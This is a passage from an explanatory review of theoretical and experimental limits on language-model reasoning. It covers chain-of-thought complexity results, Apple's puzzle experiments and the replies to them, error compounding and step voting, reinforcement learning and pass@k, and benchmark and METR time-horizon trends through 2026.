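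Their argument starts from the amount of computation a model does. A model that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs roughly N² × d operations. If the prompt describes a task that needs more operations than that, the model cannot carry it out. Checking the result often takes at least as much work, and in those cases a second model cannot do it either. They state as a theorem that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the length of the prompt. They count a lucky correct answer as a hallucination too. For proof, they cite a 1965 theorem that some problems can be solved in a longer time but not in a shorter one.

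They give three main examples. Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens means producing nᵏ strings. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ steps. They say that checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others.

The basic premise is true, since no program can finish a task that needs more steps than it performs, but the examples are much weaker. Two n × n matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt has at least that many tokens. The paper's formula then gives at least 4n⁴ × d operations, far more than n³. The theorem as stated is therefore wrong, because a task can take n³ steps and still need fewer than the model performs.

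The other two examples have similar problems. Working out how many strings there are takes one short formula, but Sikka and Sikka say that a model cannot even do that. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method in 1962 that finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 400 million steps, without comparing every route.

Their formula is also a poor estimate for short prompts. For the 17-token prompts, it gives fewer than a million operations, but they measured 109 billion. Most of the difference is work that grows in proportion to the length of the text, which the formula omits because attention dominates in very long texts.

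Checking an answer can also be easier than finding one. Factoring a large number can take a long time, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Proving that no shorter route exists is difficult, but checking that a proposed route is under 1,000 kilometres takes only 20 additions.

The most serious gap is that the formula covers only one pass over the prompt, while a model runs again for every token it writes.

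### Written steps as additional computation

In the shell game, a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the latest swap, so writing it takes a small, fixed amount of work. A longer game therefore requires more lines but no more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, generalised this to every algorithm. They used the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. In their construction, each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including its internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To take the next step, the transformer has to know which symbol is now under the machine's head. It finds out in three stages:

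1. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

A transformer can therefore reproduce t steps of the machine by writing t tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is now the length of the input. Leaving out logarithmic factors,

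TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that a transformer can solve by writing about t tokens. The symbol ⊆ means that the set on its left lies within the set on its right.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Probably little more |
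| About n | Also the shell game and any other task that tracks a fixed number of possible states |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last row includes every task that takes n³ steps, which is where Sikka and Sikka put their limit. They doubt that reasoning models escape it, for two reasons. One is that a single reasoning step might require too much computation. The Turing machine construction avoids this problem by dividing any algorithm into steps small enough for one pass.

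Their other, stronger objection is that developers allow far too few reasoning tokens for many tasks. A task with n³ steps takes a million tokens when n is 100 and a billion when n is 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably intractable in practice.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that no general shortcut removes the need for more written steps. Once the number of steps is at least the input length, n, raising that number to a slightly higher power always allows a transformer to solve some additional problems. For example, some problems need more than any fixed multiple of n² steps, whatever the transformer's parameters. The proof doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

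Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. But Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited written steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a related result for transformers that use numbers with a fixed number of bits. With T written steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

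Small models benefit greatly from writing out their steps. When Kurtulush limited Qwen-2.5-7B to 32 tokens, it got 23% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems right. With room to reason, it got 91%. On MMLU, where many questions mainly test knowledge, the score rose only from 74% to 79%. These results fit the theory but don't test the theorems, because the mathematics problems take only two to eight steps and no proof rules out answering them directly.

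### Tools and repeated calls

A model with access to a computer doesn't have to write out every step of a calculation. For the route through 20 cities, it can write a short program that uses the 1962 method, and an ordinary computer can perform the 400 million steps in seconds. Writing out those steps would take the model at least 400 million tokens.

Sikka and Sikka extend their limit to agents by assuming that an agent does no more computation than a model does in one reading of its prompt. But an agent can call a model thousands of times and save intermediate results in files between calls. They concede that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and that other researchers are combining models with more rigorous software.

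Tools and repeated calls don't help with tasks that are too large for any computer, such as listing all 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 binary digits. People and conventional software can't do those tasks either, so failing at them isn't evidence that language models are especially limited. An agent might still write the wrong program or misread its output, but a proof about the number of steps doesn't show how often that will happen.

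### The cost of attention over long inputs

Each new token draws on all the tokens before it, so a text of T tokens involves about T²/2 pairs of tokens. A text ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation for attention.

Attention takes a negligible share of the computation when the context is short. In Llama-3.1-8B, drawing on one earlier token takes about half a million operations across all the heads and layers, while using the parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token. Attention therefore takes more computation than the parameters only after about 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it takes more than 30 times as much as everything else.

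Memory is another constraint, because a model usually stores its intermediate results for every earlier token. In the setup that Merrill, Li and colleagues describe, one full attention layer needs 512 megabytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens. Sharing stored values among attention heads reduces this to 128 megabytes. Limiting attention to the last 4,096 tokens reduces it to 16 megabytes, but the layer then has no direct access to earlier tokens.

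A model may also make poor use of a long text that fits in memory. Mohsin and colleagues argue that the usable length falls well short of the advertised one, partly because training includes few examples of very distant connections. They also note that attention weights must add up to 1, so a relevant token competes with every irrelevant one. To get half the weight when all the others score zero, it needs a score of about 7 among a thousand tokens and about 14 among a million. The required score rises slowly, so better training could plausibly keep up.

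### Networks that keep a running state

Some of these limits apply to transformers but not to all neural networks. A recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it after each token. This works well for the shell game, because the summary can hold the current order of the cups. It also reduces the computation needed for long texts, since the summary does not grow. But the summary cannot hold every detail of a long document, so recurrent networks are worse than transformers at recalling exact passages.

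Merrill, Li and colleagues combined the two designs by replacing three quarters of the layers in a version of Olmo 3 with recurrent ones. Each recurrent layer needs about 1 megabyte of memory, whatever the length of the text. The researchers prove that, if the shell game is outside TC⁰, such a hybrid can solve problems that neither design can solve alone. In one such problem, the model follows a series of swaps among five variables and then uses the result to look up an entry in a long list.

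The hybrid, with 7 billion parameters, reached the same loss on web text as the comparable Olmo 3 model with 35% fewer training tokens, which is equivalent to making each unit of training compute about one and a half times as effective. After further training, it scored higher in all five main groups of tests, though very slightly lower in two of four additional ones. On a test with texts of about 64,000 tokens, it scored 85% against 71%, partly because it also represents position differently. The two models' settings differed slightly in other ways too, so the comparison was close but not perfect.

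These results support changing the architecture, but hybrids remain highly parallel, so Merrill and Sabharwal's tradeoff still applies to them in a weaker form. State space models, another recurrent family, also vary in ability. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, found that state space models with a fixed number of bits can recognise only the patterns that a finite-state machine can.

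Researchers can also add steps without adding text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run their internal values through the same layers several times before writing a token. Earlier research had shown that such a network can match any deterministic chain of thought, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. The network doesn't have to put every intermediate result into words, but each repetition still takes compute.

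### What a network can express and what training finds

A proof that a transformer cannot do something applies to every setting of its parameters, while a proof that it can shows only that some setting works. Merrill and Sabharwal designed their Turing machine simulation by hand, and training on text is not guaranteed to produce anything like it. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is connecting the formal results with how trained models behave.

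Merrill, Li and colleagues showed this connection on a small scale by training networks to track a series of updates and answer without writing out steps. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the series got longer, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. The theory correctly predicted which designs would do poorly, although the proofs don't give the length at which a transformer should start to fail.

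The theory is less informative about long chains of thought because it assumes that every step is correct. If a trained model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, and never corrects its mistakes, its chance of completing 10,000 steps without error is about 37%. Some setting of the parameters would avoid such mistakes, but only experiments can show how close training gets to it.

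## Controlled experiments on reasoning and long tasks

The proofs don't show how often a trained model makes a mistake at each step, but researchers can measure this rate. They choose a task with simple rules, such as long multiplication, and make it longer until the model fails. A program generates the problems and checks every answer, so the researchers know where the model went wrong.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) made multiplication the standard example. GPT-4 got 59% of products right when both numbers had three digits and 4% when both had four. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on more than a million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, which suggested that it had learned fragments of calculations instead of a general procedure. Later reasoning models could multiply much longer numbers. In tests by the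 computer scientist Yuntian Deng, o1 could handle about nine digits and o3-mini about thirteen.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple published the best-known experiment of this kind on reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.
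- **Checker Jumping.** A row holds n red checkers, an empty space and n blue checkers. The two colours have to change places, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A small boat has to carry n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern in as few moves as possible.

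The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, every model scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles but failed at nine.

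The models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter, although most of the token allowance was unused. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped, as the models failed at about the same puzzle size even when they only had to carry out the steps.

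Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), presenting the result as support for his long-held view that neural networks can't reason reliably about problems unlike their training data.

Some of the Apple results suggest that familiarity with a puzzle mattered. Claude could make about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it made an error after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs.

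### Length limits and impossible crossings

The first widely read reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised three main objections.

One objection was that the solutions were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. Some models stopped partway and wrote that the full list would be too long. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most of the collapses came well below the limit, but attributes them to models cutting their answers short unnecessarily. The Apple team's move-by-move records are evidence against this explanation. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, long before the model could have run out of room. The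 revised paper leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team originally counted those cases as failures. The team removed them and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle. They almost always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a precise estimate. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise, so the models may have been recalling a familiar program. The result shows that they can write down the procedure, whereas the Apple experiment tested whether they could carry it out for hundreds of moves without code.

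Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, separated these explanations using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Performance was worse when two copies of the model took turns, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

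On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this 98 times leaves two pairs for a final crossing. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So the original River Crossing results partly reflected a mistake in the test, but the Tower of Hanoi failures were real for models of that generation.

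### Later models on the same puzzles

Newer models do better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small model, solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi puzzles without any added planning system. That figure averages over puzzles with different numbers of disks, so it does not show how many disks it takes for the model to start failing.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a wider range of models and puzzles. On River Crossing, most models collapsed between the second and sixth levels of difficulty, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained accurate throughout. On Rubik's Cube, every model solved the first three levels, but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth. Many models still succeed at first and then collapse as difficulty increases, but the point of collapse has moved, and it depends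 on the combination of model and puzzle.

### The argument from compounding errors

In a March 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a general reason to expect such failures, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 1,000 steps without error about 0.004% of the time. Like the earlier calculation for a long chain of thought, this assumes a constant, independent chance of error and no corrections.

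Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw the opposite lesson from the same formula. Solving it for the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s gives

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

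Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a benchmark of single steps, yet it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. This is the illusion that the paper's title refers to. Scores on short questions can level off near 100% while the length of the tasks a model can finish, which METR's time horizons are meant to measure, keeps growing quickly.

The formula is consistent with both views. It implies that a model with any fixed error rate will fail at a long enough task, as LeCun said, but also that small improvements in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. Experiments are needed to show whether models keep making those improvements.

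### Voting on every step

A system can also reduce errors without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each move was handled by a separate call to a fairly small model, which did no long reasoning and received only the information needed for that move. At each step, the system sampled answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, and it discarded responses with signs of trouble, such as faulty formatting.

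If a wrong answer has only one form, the chance that the right one wins the vote is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps, so the system would finish the whole puzzle about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises that to about 99%. This takes a few extra calls per step, so compounding errors need not stop a system from finishing a long task if the task divides into small steps. For this puzzle, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a step.

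Voting works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this condition fails in Checker Jumping. The researchers put the winning strategy in the prompt, used a separate model call for each move and applied the same kind of voting. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, and 96% of those with 16.

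GPT-5.2 was almost always right except at a few positions, where it usually gave a wrong answer and extra votes only confirmed the mistake. If its errors had been spread evenly, the puzzle with 16 checkers would have been the hardest of the three. Different models had trouble at different positions, so the difficulty depended on the model as well as the puzzle.

The researchers found that having the model predict eight moves ahead often corrected its errors at these positions. Their system does this whenever the first votes disagree, then combines predictions from the current position and the one before it. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The result is encouraging, but the method needs many more model calls, and the researchers supplied the strategy.

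### When models see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested LeCun's assumption that accuracy stays constant, using a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired many five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without chains of thought. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without error. Larger models completed considerably more turns before making an error, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, although each family had only three or four sizes.

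The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers, varying the share that were wrong from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, so length itself reduced accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. This is probably because pre-training teaches a model to continue text in the way it began, so a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

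Scale helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns if the record of their earlier answers was correct, but they did worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because of their reinforcement learning, or because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers and the setup removed their earlier chains of thought. Removing the old record also helped models that did not reason.

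Sinha and colleagues found a failure that persisted as models grew but disappeared with a different kind of training. This is a warning against inferring permanent limits from laboratory tasks. A controlled experiment can show that particular models fail under particular conditions, and it can identify a cause by changing one condition at a time. A failure that persists across model sizes is stronger evidence of a limit than a single failure, because it suggests that size alone won't remove it. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

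A second version of the test gave the model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, could not manage more than six words. The results for reasoning models were much better:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per step, if independent |
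|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 9,800 |

The models date from 2025, so the table shows how widely models of one generation could differ, not what the best can do now. Adding numbers is also easier than most long tasks, because there is only one sensible plan and a model can add parts of the list separately before combining them. Reliable work over many steps requires success on this task, but it also requires much more.

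### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reasoning models owe much of their reliability to reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning also lets them solve new problems. The paper uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

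Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each one 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45%, compared with 10% for the base model. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only the first.

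Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison of models with 32 billion parameters, the base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, while making some rarer ones less likely. Training on a stronger model's worked answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

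A large k can inflate the score of a model that guesses. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the successful chains of thought by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined, so guessing does not explain the whole result.

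Researchers at the chip company Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original was weak. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both were given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The original had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a plain base model.

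The Apple experiments also gave mixed results. With equal numbers of tokens, Shojaee and colleagues found little difference between reasoning and ordinary models on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. The reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. The team could not tell whether the lead grew because AIME 2025 needed more reasoning or because less of it had leaked into the training data. The reasoning models also led on medium-sized puzzles, even over many attempts.

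Reinforcement learning can add ability, at least on tasks where the starting model was weak, but short training on familiar mathematics may add little. Even on the more pessimistic reading, the practical gains could be large. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time completes the task once in ten billion attempts. Raising that rate to 90% gives it a 35% chance of completing the task, without any new ability on the individual steps.

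### Two tasks on which larger models did worse

Most of the experiments above found that larger or newer models lasted longer. Two studies from 2026 report the reverse on particular tasks.

*When Less is More* (2026) trained models to compress text. A compressor turned each passage into a small number of numerical summaries, and a second model, with 8 billion parameters, tried to reconstruct the original from them. The compressors ranged from 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters. Some passages contained deliberate changes to well-known facts, such as Einstein being born in France, and the researchers asked questions that depended on those changes.

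When the summaries were a sixteenth as long as the text, the 90-billion-parameter Llama compressor reproduced the wording slightly better than the 3-billion-parameter one. But it preserved the altered facts well enough for a correct answer only 65% of the time, compared with 82% for the smaller compressor. On questions about details such as who did what to whom, the larger one scored 60% and the smaller one 83%. The larger compressor tended to replace what the passage said with what was usually true, or to paraphrase it in a way that changed its meaning. The Qwen family showed a similar decline above 4 billion parameters.

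The larger compressors reached a lower training loss, but that loss did not capture faithfulness closely enough. An objective that penalised changes of meaning might reverse the result. Chatbots normally read the full text rather than such summaries, so the finding applies most directly to systems that compress long documents to save computation.

*PHRBench* (2026) provides more mixed evidence. It gave 18 models 460 questions about chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, each with either true background information or a version of it containing a false statement. The false statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and larger models usually lost more.

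| Model | Accuracy with true context | Accuracy with false context | Share of responses that corrected the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 24.6% | 20.6% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 44.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 48.5% | 41.0% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 47.4% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 4% |

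The larger Qwen2.5 model lost twice as many points as the smaller one, but it had more correct answers to begin with, and both models lost about a sixth of theirs. The larger model also remained far more accurate with false context and corrected the falsehood more often. Qwen3 is a better example of size doing harm, because the model with 32 billion parameters scored lower with false context than the one with 8 billion, although the next size up scored higher than both.

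GPT-5.2 had the largest loss and rarely corrected the false statement. Its recorded responses averaged about 45 tokens, while those of the largest Qwen3 model averaged more than 400. GPT-5.2 may have done badly because it answered almost immediately, unless the token count left out some of its reasoning. Running it again with more reasoning would show how much of the loss came from answering so quickly.

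## The pace of progress on benchmarks and time horizons

Most of the experiments above tested only a few models on one kind of task, which isn't enough to judge the yearly pace of progress. A slowdown looks different in each of the common measures, and ordinary benchmarks appear to show one even when progress hasn't slowed.

### Why every benchmark flattens

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it stops rising once models have mastered the test. Suppose capability rises by exactly 10 points a year on a scale with no upper limit, and a model at 150 on that scale answers half of a test's questions correctly. The scores might then look like this:

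| Year | Capability | Test score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 2% | |
| 2 | 140 | 12% | 10 points |
| 3 | 150 | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 160 | 88% | 38 points |
| 5 | 170 | 98% | 10 points |

Capability rises at a constant pace, but someone who followed only the scores would conclude that progress sped up sharply in the third year and slowed sharply in the fifth.

Faulty questions make benchmark scores level off sooner. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a model that is always right will score about 90%, and no later model will legitimately do better.

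### Two hard tests that fell within about a year

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts players into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. According to the foundation's paper, the highest-scoring frontier model at the test's release was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

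On the same day, the foundation also recorded 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference came from the harness, the program that connects a model to its task and manages what the model can see. The higher score was achieved with context-management features designed by OpenAI, and the lower one with the foundation's standard harness, which it prefers for comparing companies. Comparing July's 30% with September's 99.9% instead of the lower score would more than double the apparent gain.

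Scores rose about as fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

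The exact size of the rise is meaningless because the problems changed, but that change can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4 had roughly the same share of errors as the rest of FrontierMath, more than half of its original problems were free of errors, and the best model of July 2025 still solved only two or three.

Both results are strong evidence against a general slowdown up to September 2026. Neither test can measure much further progress, because when one model scores nearly 100%, a better one can score only slightly higher.

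### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the ceiling by combining benchmarks of very different difficulty. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values of all three that best fit all the known scores. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra can be compared even if they were not run on the same benchmarks, because models released between them were run on both the older benchmarks and the newer ones. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

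The example table above uses this formula, with D at 150 and a at 0.2. With these values, every 10-point rise multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4, whether the model starts at 2% or 88%. If the index rises in a straight line, the odds of success on any given test therefore multiply by the same factor each year. A slowdown would bend the line downwards.

The best score has risen as follows:

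| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so scores shift by a few tenths between editions (GPT-4 scores 126.2 in another edition). Using data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data to 1 September 2026, it later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rise works out at about 16 points a year.

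Given the index's margins of error, these figures are too close together to show any change of pace since 2024. The earlier acceleration is clearer, but it partly reflects the choice of starting point, because the best score had barely moved in the year before April 2024. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, beginning with o1-preview.

Public models may also give a dated picture. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone can support the view that its pace has not changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic make that view much harder to defend. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have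 been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger than it was.

The index has weaknesses too. It covers the same well-defined, easily graded tasks as the benchmarks it is built from, and once most of those benchmarks are saturated, only a few hard tests separate the newest models. Its scale also depends on the assumed S-curve, since a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

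### How METR turns human working time into a score

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures time horizons:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
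2. A model attempts each task six times, using a harness that gives it tools and limits its tokens and time. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the fitted curve.

The fitted curve is the same kind of S-curve that Epoch uses, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. One way to write it is

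P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These imply a β of about 0.58, which is a gentle slope. The model had a reasonable chance at some very long tasks and still failed at a fair number of short ones.

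A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon isn't how long a model can work alone. The even chance of success at that length is also an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its estimated horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

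Because difficulty is measured on a logarithmic scale, steady progress means a constant doubling time, and a slowdown means a longer one. The number of hours added each year is a poor guide to whether progress is slowing. If the horizon went from 1 hour to 10 in one year and from 10 to 40 in the next, the second year would add more than three times as many hours, but growth would have slowed from tenfold to fourfold.

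### Faster doubling, on a changing set of tasks

METR expanded its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228. It recalculated the doubling time of the 50% horizon for three periods, with confidence intervals for some of them:

| Period | Old suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

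The expanded suite's figure for the full period uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. On both suites, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, which means growth has sped up.

How much the trend has accelerated depends on the tasks used to measure it. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the original GPT-4's on the old suite, and is about 61 times as long on the expanded one. METR attributes most such changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 overlaps heavily with the interval for the full period on the old suite, but lies just below it on the expanded one.

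In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, so it has little effect on a trend that spans many doublings.

### Why the estimates gave out above 16 hours

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The expanded suite had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. It used estimates of how long the rest take.

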